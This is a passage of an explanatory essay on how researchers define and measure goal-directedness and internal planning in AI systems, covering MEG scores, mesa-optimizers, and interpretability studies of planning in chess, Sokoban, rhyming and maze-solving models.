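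Everitt's reply is consistent with the definition, but it also allows many ordinary objects to pass the test. A bottle cap would have been different if bottles had wider necks, and a plumber who picked out a rock to block a pipe would have picked a different one if the pipe had been wider. In these cases the designer or the plumber adapts, which doesn't help anyone predict what the object will do next. This difference matters for the agent that ran to the coin's old place. Retraining with coins in varied places would probably have changed its policy, but the agent as trained went to the wrong place. To predict what a system will do after its release, we need to know what it can adapt to by itself.

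A language model with frozen weights can still respond to what it reads. In one experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, GPT-OSS-20B moved through small mazes described in text. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal square, the model fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, and the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. Its behaviour thus depended largely on whether the key was useful. But the model was still somewhat drawn to the key when it was useless. Without the door, 75% of the model's suboptimal moves went towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short paths with a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

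Passing many tests of this kind requires something like knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent that adapts well to a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings. Levine explains the method of proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments, one that works only on patients with a hidden condition and one that works only on patients without it. The experimenter varies the share of patients with the condition and tells the agent each new share. If the agent switches to the first treatment when the share passes 25%, it is acting as if that treatment cures three times as large a proportion of the patients it suits as the second does of those it suits, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. With enough switching points, the experimenter can reconstruct the whole model. However, the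 experimenter must already know the agent's goal, and the theorem does not establish how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally.

*Discovering Agents* guarantees correct results only under strong assumptions. The agents must always choose optimally, and the experimenters must be able to give every variable any mechanism they like, in a way the agents can learn about. Its procedure also assumes that separate agents have separate utilities. When a person and a robot share one utility, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

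### How well a goal predicts, compared with chance

Two years later, some of the same researchers replaced the yes-or-no answer with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Goal-Directedness*). MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that the system optimizes a given utility function than by guessing at random. This follows Dennett's idea that a goal is worth ascribing when it helps to predict behaviour.

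A utility function alone does not predict how often a system will make mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success a system could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the system. For a single choice, these policies all have the form

P_β(a) = exp(β · u(a)) / Σ_b exp(β · u(b))

where u(a) is the expected utility of option a, given what the system observes, and the sum runs over all the options b. The number β says how strongly the policy favours better options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes. The score uses whichever β predicts the system best:

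MEG = max over β of E[ Σ (log P_β(the system's choice) − log(1/n)) ]

Here n is the number of options, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

Take a mouse in the middle of a row that sees cheese on the left or the right, with equal probability, and goes to it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The algorithm for finding β compares the mouse's average utility, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, with that of the model policy:

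- At β = 0 the model gets the cheese half the time and averages 0. The mouse does better, so β has to rise.
- At β = 1 the model gets the cheese 88% of the time and averages 0.76. The mouse does worse, so β has to fall.
- At β = 0.69 the model also averages 0.6, and the search stops.

This procedure cannot get stuck at a wrong answer, because the quality of the prediction has only one peak as β varies. When there are several decisions in a row, the algorithm works backwards from the last one, so that the value of each option includes what the model policy could achieve afterwards. It repeats this calculation every time it adjusts β.

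The best model gives the mouse's choices an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19 in natural-log units (nats), or 0.28 bits. In general, a system that makes the right choice with probability p, whichever side the cheese is on, scores

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Chance of going to the cheese | Score in bits |
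|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 |

The scores are symmetrical because β can be negative, in which case the model policy favours worse options. A mouse that avoids the cheese nine times out of ten therefore scores as high as one that finds it nine times out of ten. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the system's performance is to be accidental, and that consistent failure isn't accidental either. They also offer a version that gives a negative score to anything that does worse than random. That version is better for working out what the mouse's goal is, since the unsigned score doesn't distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it.

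A mouse that always turns right is perfectly predictable, but it gets the cheese only half the time, so it scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese and 1 bit for the goal of reaching the right-hand square. MEG therefore distinguishes a fixed habit from the pursuit of cheese as long as the cheese moves around.

### Properties of the measure

Adding a constant to the utility function, or multiplying it by any number except zero, does not change the MEG score. Simpler methods lack this property. With β fixed at 1, a mouse that always finds the cheese gets an average log-probability of −0.13, but doubling all the utilities raises this to −0.018, although neither the mouse nor its preferences have changed. In MEG, β halves when the utilities double, so the score stays the same.

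The score is never negative in the standard version. It is 0 for a system that chooses uniformly at random, and it reaches its maximum when the system always takes the only best option. That maximum is the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. It is higher when there are more decisions because each one is another opportunity for evidence. The score is also 0 when the system's choices don't affect the utility, because every policy then does equally well and the most random one is to choose uniformly.

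Another theorem shows that if a system's choices affect a later result only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high for some utility over the intermediate result as for any utility over the later one. A system working towards something next week must then also appear to be working towards something tomorrow. This is useful for researchers who cannot watch the system for long.

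When nobody knows which utility function to test, MEG is the highest score among a class of them. For a variable with two values, such as getting or missing the cheese, only three functions need checking: one that ranks getting the cheese higher, one that ranks missing it higher and one that ranks them equally. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust its parameters together with β. This search can stop at a function that scores higher than similar ones but not highest overall, so it yields only a lower bound on MEG.

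The class of utility functions must not include every function of the system's own actions, because any deterministic policy would then get the maximum score, as with Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goals over other variables, such as positions in a maze, and warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little.

They tried the measure in a small simulated world of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and earns 10 points for being on the goal square in the top right. It loses 10 on the cliff squares between them and 1 on any other square, and at each step there is a 30% chance that wind pushes it one square towards the cliff. In one experiment the agent made a share of its moves at random. In the other it always acted optimally, and the researchers made the goal region longer and thus easier to reach. The scores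 are in nats:

| Agent | Score for the actual reward | Highest score found for any utility over squares |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal length 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal length 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal length 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal length 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50% random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random moves | 0.008 | 0.091 |

A longer goal region generally lowers the score for the actual reward, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of trying. The scores in the last column stay high because the optimal agent heads for the nearest goal squares, which fits a narrower goal very well. In the first row, the search over all utilities gave a lower score than the actual reward did, which shows why its result is only a lower bound.

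The score falls surprisingly steeply, from 37.8 to 2.4, when a tenth of the moves are random. This is probably because serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones under the model policy, whereas this agent was as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. A system that is plainly heading for the goal can therefore score low if its mistakes don't follow the pattern in the model policy.

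MEG can also score a system too high. Suppose we model the water-blocking rock's size as a "choice" between two options, only one of which fits the pipe. The rock always has the size that fits, so it scores the full 1 bit for blocking water. If we randomly swap the pipe in half the trials for one that only the other size fits, the rock succeeds half the time and scores 0, like the mouse that always turns right. MacDermott and colleagues suggest running the measure on data from interventions, although they leave this to future work. The rock example strongly supports doing so, because varying the pipe shows that the fit was accidental.

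### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard criticise MEG using a series of cases, several of which the measure already handles. In the first, the maze contains no cheese, so every strategy is equally good. They argue that wandering then looks the same as pursuing cheese, and that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

But MEG gives the mouse a score of 0 in this maze. A footnote in the paper acknowledges this and replies that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but it still puts every behaviour at the bottom of the scale. A better objection is that a hungry mouse might really be searching for cheese in an empty maze, as a cat may wait at an empty hole. The measure can't detect this from the empty maze alone, so an experimenter would have to put the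 mouse in mazes where its choices affect whether it finds cheese.

The second case replaces the mouse with a stone that cannot move. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the theorem about influence may cover this case. The stone has only one option (n = 1), so its behaviour cannot be predicted better than chance by assigning it a goal.

In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They say the theorem might not apply here, depending on how one draws the model, because the mouse's moves could lead to different states with the same utility. But the reasoning behind the theorem still applies. If every policy reaches the hole with certainty, every policy has the same expected utility, and the score is 0 however one draws the model. The mouse could get a positive score for reaching the hole quickly or by a scenic route, but those are different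 goals, which its choices affect.

Rajcic and Søgaard mention a possible remedy for such cases, a measure that separates willingness from ability. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, first estimate what an agent could achieve if it fully used its abilities. That level of performance scores 1, random performance scores 0, and anything worse than random is negative. An agent that measures blocks badly cannot build the best tower, but it still scores 1 if it does its best. This helps to distinguish a weak agent from an unwilling one. It doesn't help with the stone, whose best performance is the same as its random performance, so 0 and 1 would mark the same result.

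MEG can also make some allowance for ability. Suppose a mouse always follows its nose, which points to the cheese only 80% of the time. The mouse scores 0.28 bits in a model where it observes the cheese, but 1 bit in a model where it observes only the smell, because following the smell is then the best it can do. The researcher has to know what the mouse perceives in order to choose between these models.

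### Two mice

In the next case, two mice can smell the same cheese, and each takes account of what the other does. Rajcic and Søgaard draw an arrow from each mouse's decision to the other's. MEG's causal models, which calculate probabilities by following the arrows from causes to effects, do not allow such a loop. Rajcic and Søgaard also object that these models assume that one agent's utility does not depend on what other agents decide.

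The loop comes partly from the way the case is described. If the mice move at the same moment, neither can see the other's move, and if they take turns, each move depends only on earlier ones. The mice's policies can depend on each other, however, and *Discovering Agents* allows loops between policies. If the second mouse has a settled policy, a researcher can also treat that mouse as part of the maze and calculate the first mouse's score as usual.

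The objection is much stronger when both mice keep learning. Calculating MEG requires working out how well the first mouse would do under other policies, and the second mouse might respond differently to each. One approach from game theory is to look for an equilibrium, a pair of policies such that neither mouse would gain by changing its own. But Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions and also requires many assumptions about what each mouse knows. If one mouse runs away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. If the mice cooperate and share any cheese they find, the procedure in *Discovering Agents* treats them as one agent. There is no general way to answer this objection using MEG, and many AI systems now work alongside other systems that respond to them.

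### Which of many finer goals

Rajcic and Søgaard ask which cheese the mouse wants, when it wants it, and whether the legal right to the cheese would satisfy it. They also ask how to tell the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin.

MEG doesn't solve this problem, because two utility functions that rank the options in the same way in every situation tested may get exactly the same score. For example, "reach a door" and "reach something red" would score the same in mazes where every door is red. The cliff experiment suggests that MEG may even give higher scores to goals that are too narrow, since a few of the goal squares scored higher than the whole region that earned the reward. Experimenters can distinguish two particular goals by testing a situation in which those goals would lead to different choices, but there are too many pairs to test them all.

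However, uncertainty about the mouse's exact goal is no reason to doubt that it has one. If the mouse finds the cheese wherever the experimenters put it, and changes direction when they change the ice, then any goal that fits its behaviour has to explain why it goes to the cheese under those conditions. Knowing this is enough for many predictions.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system can settle what behavioural tests leave open. Different systems, or even different parts of the same system, could pursue the same goal, such as cheese, by entirely different internal means. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system, as when an astronaut travels to Venus but thinks of it only as the Evening Star. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained a separate classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had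 learned. When there was enough data to judge, this classifier did no better than chance.

This experiment is weak evidence that goals leave no trace inside a system. Each network's weights determine how it sorts new examples, so someone could identify its task by running it on examples from both tasks. The weights therefore contained the information, but this type of classifier failed to extract it. Sorting points into two groups is also a poor stand-in for pursuing a goal, because the network's answers don't affect the points it receives.

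Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. They would rather put AI systems into realistic simulations with other agents and watch how the systems' behaviour develops under different constraints, without first trying to identify a goal. They acknowledge that people may come to use AI systems in ways that today's simulations don't include. Their proposal resembles Kenton and colleagues' test, because each change of constraints is an intervention. To predict a system's behaviour under constraints that nobody has simulated, researchers would still have to infer from the simulated cases what that behaviour depends on.

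## Search and represented goals inside the system

A researcher can look inside a system to see how it produces its behaviour, instead of inferring from many trials what that behaviour depends on. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through options and scores them by an objective it represents. Two systems with the same inputs and outputs can therefore differ in whether they are optimizers, because they may run different algorithms.

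### Why search should matter

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's behavioural objective from its mesa-objective. The behavioural objective is what an observer would infer from watching the system. Every system has one, even if it is as trivial as "behave like a bottle cap". A trained system has a mesa-objective only if it compares options, and the mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to compare them.

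Suppose two agents do equally well in training mazes where every door is red. One has memorized the turns for each maze, while the other searches each maze for a route to something red. In an unfamiliar maze, the memorized turns are useless, but the second agent heads for a red object, whether or not it is a door. Someone who had found the search and its objective in the second agent could have predicted this difference.

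Hubinger and colleagues also give a simple model of when training will produce a search. Training can supply P bits of optimization power, and there are N kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. Building a search that contributes x bits in each situation costs f(x) bits, and training spreads the rest over all N. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose, for illustration, that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x²:

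| Kinds of situation (N) | Best x | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

In Hubinger and colleagues' model, search hardly helps when there are few kinds of situation, but when there are 200, it is worth devoting the whole budget to search. They admit that the model makes questionable assumptions. The weakest is probably that every situation needs its own policy, since one good habit often works in many situations.

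### A table that plays perfect chess

A lookup table that plays perfect chess would have to store a best move for each of the more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions. Hubinger and colleagues say a model that learns the right output for each input separately can never be an optimizer.

The argument about new situations does not apply to ordinary chess, because the table already covers every position. The table also passes the tests based on prediction, since "it plays to win" is far shorter than the list of moves. The table differs from a program that searches when someone changes the rules. Suppose stalemate now counts as a win for the player who forces it. A programmer can change the line that scores stalemate in the searching program, and it will play differently wherever that matters. The table will keep giving the old moves until someone recalculates it, which takes a search. The process that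 compiled the table was therefore aiming at a win, and the table only stores the results. But someone who only plays ordinary chess against the table loses nothing by assuming that it is trying to win.

A system with trained habits falls between one that looks up its moves in a table and one that searches for them. A few rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses. A chess network might learn to recognize the shape of a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, without working out what happens next. It could then play forks in new positions, so success in a new position doesn't prove that a network searches. A better test would use positions in which playing the familiar pattern is a mistake.

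### Selection and control

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski thinks the criterion leaves out an important kind of optimizer. In *Selection vs Control*, he describes a selection process, such as natural selection, as one that tries many options, gets feedback on each and keeps the best, so only the final choice matters. A controller, such as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path and cannot go back, so every decision counts.

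A missile may contain a simple model of where its target is going and calculate its course from a formula. Demski points out that such a missile has no goal under the 2019 definition, even though it represents its objective and works out how to reach it. The definition also excludes plants, which he compares to very complex thermostats. A chess program qualifies because it is a controller with selection inside. It considers many possible moves before making each irreversible one. He suspects that systems become "agent-like" somewhere before that stage.

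The motor that balances a pole shows why he may be right. With a fixed multiplier for the tilt, it only applied an engineer's solution. But suppose the motor measures how fast the pole falls and calculates the multiplier itself. If the tilt grows at a times its own size, and the cost to keep low is ∫ (qx² + u²) dt, the best push is

u = −(a + √(a² + q))·x

With a = 1 and q = 3, this gives the old multiplier of 3. If someone fits a pole that falls twice as fast, the motor changes its multiplier to about 4.65. If the designer raises q to 8 for the original pole, because tilt has become more costly, the multiplier becomes 4. Search mattered because it lets a system apply its objective in new conditions, and this motor does that without ever comparing two options. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective, and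 the motor is good evidence that it isn't necessary.

Requiring search would also exclude much of what people do. A driver who brakes at a red light usually compares no options, and a strong chess player often sees the right move immediately. Hubinger and colleagues count humans as optimizers because some human behaviour comes from search, so they apply the criterion to the whole person and not to each act. This seems reasonable if the person can search when a habit fails. A driver whose brakes fail will start to consider the handbrake or a lower gear, which makes it natural to say that she was trying to stop all along.

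Demski ends by suggesting, more radically, that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. An engineer can study a training algorithm as a selection process, or treat it as a controller and ask how well its one final output does in the world. This challenges the claim that internal structure settles whether a system is an optimizer, because someone has to describe the structure before applying the criterion. Many neural networks, including some that label photographs, calculate a number for every possible output and favour the highest. On a loose reading, they are already searching through options scored by an objective. Hubinger and colleagues say that such networks are generally not optimizers. To exclude them, the criterion must require that the scores depend on what each option would lead to.

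*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines planning by three features that researchers can look for in a network. Under this definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

Researchers have two main tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some fact, such as a future move, from a network's internal activity. If it succeeds where a suitable control fails, the activity contains information about that fact, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene by changing the activity and seeing whether the behaviour changes as expected. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, since a different probe might have succeeded, as with the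 classifier that Rajcic and Søgaard trained on raw weights.

### Looking ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search that programmers wrote. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search, so that it chose each move in a single pass through its 15 layers. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

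In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity for h4 should influence whether it plays the knight to g6. The researchers tested this by running the network on a slightly altered board and copying its activity for one square, in one layer, into a run on the original board. In the tenth layer, copying the activity for the square of White's second move cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares unrelated to these moves or to the alteration had an average effect of 0.55.

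They also found a component that often passes information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read the later move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

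These results are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult positions, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play, as a search would. A year later, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reported evidence that it considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

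Even so, the network does not always play the move its look-ahead supports. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to its earlier layers to see which move each layer would have chosen. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The usual signs of look-ahead were present, but the last layers favoured safer play, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

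The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97.0% of these puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than after the move the network chose. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's activity to weaken its preference for safety, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles, so that preference had probably kept it from playing the winning move in most of them. Anyone who inferred from the look-ahead that the network would play whatever wins would have been wrong about all 8,648 puzzles. To predict behaviour from an internal search, we also need to know what else influences the output.

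### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, without any built-in model of how the game works. They trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes given only the picture of the board did much worse. The decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

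The routes also changed as the network worked, growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Some shifted when the first route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the probes predicted its future behaviour more accurately, as expected if the network was using the time to refine a plan. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from such pauses only once the probes could decode these directions well.

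For the intervention, they built levels with a short solution, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then used the directions the probes had learned to alter the network's activity, marking squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use and pointing the agent towards the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made changes of similar size using probes with random weights.

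| Layer | Agent's own route | Same, random control | Route of a box | Same, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is the clearest case of a trained network forming a plan and acting on it. The evidence that it evaluates its plans is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which a decoded route changed for the better. Bush and colleagues therefore come close to showing the search that the 2019 definition requires, but their probes found only routes and did not locate the represented objective by which the network prefers one route to another.

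### Rhymes chosen in advance

In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, which produces text one piece at a time, chooses a rhyme before it writes a line of verse or only when it reaches the end. They gave it the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it began this second line, its internal activity already contained components that the researchers associated with the word "rabbit". When they suppressed those components, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". Inserting the word "green" made the line end in "green", even though that doesn't rhyme.

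The suppression changed the middle of the line as well as the end, which suggests the model was using the planned word to choose the words before it. But the evidence came from a few examples in a single model that outsiders couldn't inspect. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the Plan?*, 2026) devised a simpler method and applied it to 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added one and a half times the difference to the model's activity at a single point in a new poem. They did this for 20 pairs of rhymes.

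Given a line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" as the next line. When steered towards "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check whether the middle of the second line led up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to finish what was left. Every model still produced the original rhyme more often than chance. They also found that steering a model towards a different answer to a question changed whether it wrote "a" or "an" before the answer.

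Ma and Rui reached a more cautious conclusion in *Where's the Plan?* (2026). They tested three families of open models and could read the coming rhyme at the boundary between the lines in all three, more clearly in larger models. But when they replaced the activity there, only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on it. Part of the disagreement may come from where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues picked the most effective place for each model and pair of rhymes, which could be the last word of the first line. That word already carries the sound to be rhymed, so a model may look back at it while writing, without having stored a choice of rhyme at the boundary. The models would still be preparing for the rhyme before they reached it, but most of them wouldn't rely on the boundary activity that the probe reads.

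### A language-model agent from outside and inside

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes in one system. Besides the mazes with keys and doors, the researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B ordinary mazes from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with varying numbers of walls. The model saw the whole maze as text and chose one step at a time. Every step was optimal in open grids, but only 66.6% were in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference to the model's performance.

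The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activity just before it began writing out its reasoning. For 11 by 11 mazes, a small neural network identified 75.7% of the squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. The reconstructed maps usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but often missed walls.

These maps offer a way to tell a confused agent from an aimless one. If the model's picture of the maze is wrong, a mistaken step may still be optimal according to that picture. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were mistakes in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers take this as a sign that many failures came from poor information rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The figure is suggestive, but some matches would occur by chance, since there are only four possible steps and often two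 are optimal. Overall, the model's steps also fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded map, so the map must have missed something the model used. The fit improved when the researchers allowed up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal, but extra candidates also make it easier for any step to count as optimal.

Another probe tried to read the model's next ten steps all at once, so that it couldn't build a plausible route from its own earlier guesses. Its success depended on whether it read the activity before or after the written reasoning:

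| What the probe had to predict | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next step | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| The next five steps, all correct | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

Reasoning seems to sharpen the information about the next step while degrading the information about the longer route. Comparing the five-step result with random guessing makes it look stronger than it is, because routes often continue in the same direction, and a probe can learn that pattern without finding a plan.

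The interventions mostly failed. The researchers copied the model's activity on one maze into its run on another that called for a different step. Copying a single layer never changed the step in 456 attempts, even at the places where the probes had worked. Copying all layers at once changed it, but only at the text describing the maze or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the maze is close to giving it another maze, so this doesn't show that the model uses the decoded map or plan. The information may be spread over many layers, as the researchers suggest, or the model may rely on something the probes didn't capture. For now, the behavioural tests are the stronger evidence that this agent pursues the goal square.

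### A classifier for goal-directedness

The probes so far read particular moves, rhymes or maps. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to train a classifier to detect goal-directedness itself. They compare how likely a policy is to arise in two ways: by choosing a reward function at random and finding a policy that is optimal for it, or by choosing a policy at random. The score is the ratio

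G = P(policy | random reward) / P(policy | random policy)

Suppose an agent can stay in its room or move to the other of two rooms. There are four policies, so each has a probability of 1/4 if we choose one at random. If we instead choose a random reward for each room, the best policy is to go to the better room and stay there. The two policies that settle in one room then have a probability of 1/2 each, so their score G is 2 (1/2 divided by 1/4). The other two policies, staying wherever one starts and always moving, score 0. Larger problems have too many policies to list, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on examples of policies chosen at random and policies that are best for a random reward. If the classifier gives a policy a probability c of having come from a random reward, G is c/(1 − c).

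In random environments with ten states, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state, since optimal policies do this less often. Xu and Rivera also make a stricter comparison between policies that are optimal for rewards in only a few states and policies that are optimal for rewards in every state. Policies for rewards in only a few states should have to look further ahead.

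They adapted this comparison to a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies on mathematics problems using the error on every piece of text, and others using the error on only one or ten randomly chosen pieces. A classifier learned to use the copies' internal activity to tell them apart, and it still correctly ranked copies trained on a different set of problems. Its accuracy was above 70%.

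This is evidence that a training method leaves a recognizable trace, but it falls far short of showing that the classifier detects goals. All the copies were learning to reproduce text, and nobody had shown that those with sparser feedback looked further ahead or pursued anything more persistently. The classifier may have detected only how much feedback each copy received. Xu and Rivera also deliberately kept their definition neutral about internal structure, so even a perfect classifier of this kind could give a lookup table a high score. To test whether the classifier detects goals, researchers could apply it to the Sokoban network at different stages of training and see whether the score rises when the plans begin to control the agent's moves.

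## Whether a goal belongs to the system or to the choice of description

Anyone who tests a system for goals has to make some choices first. Orseau and colleagues had to list the goals their triangle might have, and Flint had to decide whether to describe cooling tea by its temperature or by the arrangement of its molecules. Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can avoid such choices. They conclude that a system has agency, the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, only relative to a "reference frame", meaning the commitments an observer brings to the question.

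They start from a definition with four conditions, and argue that an observer has to settle something in advance to judge each of them. For a thermostat, the choices might be these:

- **Boundary.** An agent must be separate from its surroundings. The thermostat could be the box on the wall, or the box and the heater together.
- **Source of action.** An agent must produce its own actions. Whether the thermostat does so depends on which causes the observer includes in the model.
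- **Goal.** An agent must have a goal or norm. The observer has to decide what counts as a meaningful one.
- **Adaptivity.** An agent must adjust its behaviour in pursuit of the goal. Switching on the heater could count as adjusting, or as following the same fixed rule as before.

Since an agent has to meet all four conditions, Abel and colleagues infer that agency depends on the frame. They also call the choices "arbitrary", which is a much stronger claim. If it were true, no fact could settle a disagreement about whether a thermostat has a goal.

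### Relative but not arbitrary

Velocity is relative to a frame too. Suppose a woman walks at 2 metres per second towards the front of a train travelling at 30. She is moving at 2 metres per second relative to the carriage and 32 relative to the ground. Relative to another train overtaking at 35, she is moving backwards at 3. These answers are equally correct, but anyone who chooses the ground as the frame must get 32. Some relations hold in every frame. Observers on the ground and on both trains will agree that she gains 2 metres per second on a man sitting further along the carriage, and that she reaches him.

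Abel and colleagues seem to accept only some frames. They write that most agents have many "plausible" boundaries, which implies that others are implausible. They leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest predictive power as a possible criterion. They have not yet defined frames mathematically or proved their main claim. Some of their supporting claims are also weaker than their conclusion. For example, they claim only that two plausible models sometimes disagree about the source of action. This doesn't show that plausible models always disagree, just as the existence of borderline cases of baldness doesn't show that every case is borderline.

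### Drawing the boundary

Abel and colleagues cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick. We might count the stick as part of her when she uses it to feel her way, but not when she only carries it. They also rely on *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019), which studies the same problem in machine learning. A program that learns a video game often shrinks the screen image first, and researchers can count this step as part of the program or part of the game.

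Jiang's simplest example has two equally common situations, A and B. The program has only one action, which earns 1 in A and nothing in B. It can't tell A from B, so it predicts a reward of 0.5 in both. If we count this confusion as part of the program, A and B are separate situations and both predictions are wrong. If we count it as part of the environment, there is a single situation with a random reward, and the prediction is exactly right. A standard analysis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 under the second description but only −0.5 under the first, although no reward is negative.

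The program does the same thing and earns 0.5 on average wherever we draw the boundary. Jiang therefore derives a guarantee from quantities that don't depend on the boundary, and this gives 0.5 in both cases. The different answers came from the earlier method of analysis.

Moving the boundary of a thermostat changes which system we are asking about. The box on the wall produces an electrical signal, while the box and heater together produce heat. These descriptions are compatible, and both imply that the room will get more heat when someone opens a window. A realist, who thinks that facts about a system settle whether it has a goal, can accept that we have to say which system we mean, just as we have to say whether a parcel includes its string before we can say what it weighs.

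### A gas that wants to shrink

In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) concludes, more radically, that observers create agents by choosing the agents' boundaries. Samengo starts from the idea that a goal-directed system reaches the same end from many starting points, so its entropy, which roughly measures how many states it could be in, falls.

The main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, so eventually they are all on the left. Suppose there are 100 molecules and we record only which chamber each is in. At the start this takes 100 bits, and at the end it takes none. Someone who sees only the gas might say that it wants to shrink. But the demon had to record where each molecule started, so its memory, initially blank, now contains 100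 bits. The entropy falls from 100 bits to zero if we count only the gas, but stays at 100 if we include the demon. Samengo concludes that purposeful agents do not exist in themselves and are "a mental construct of observers".

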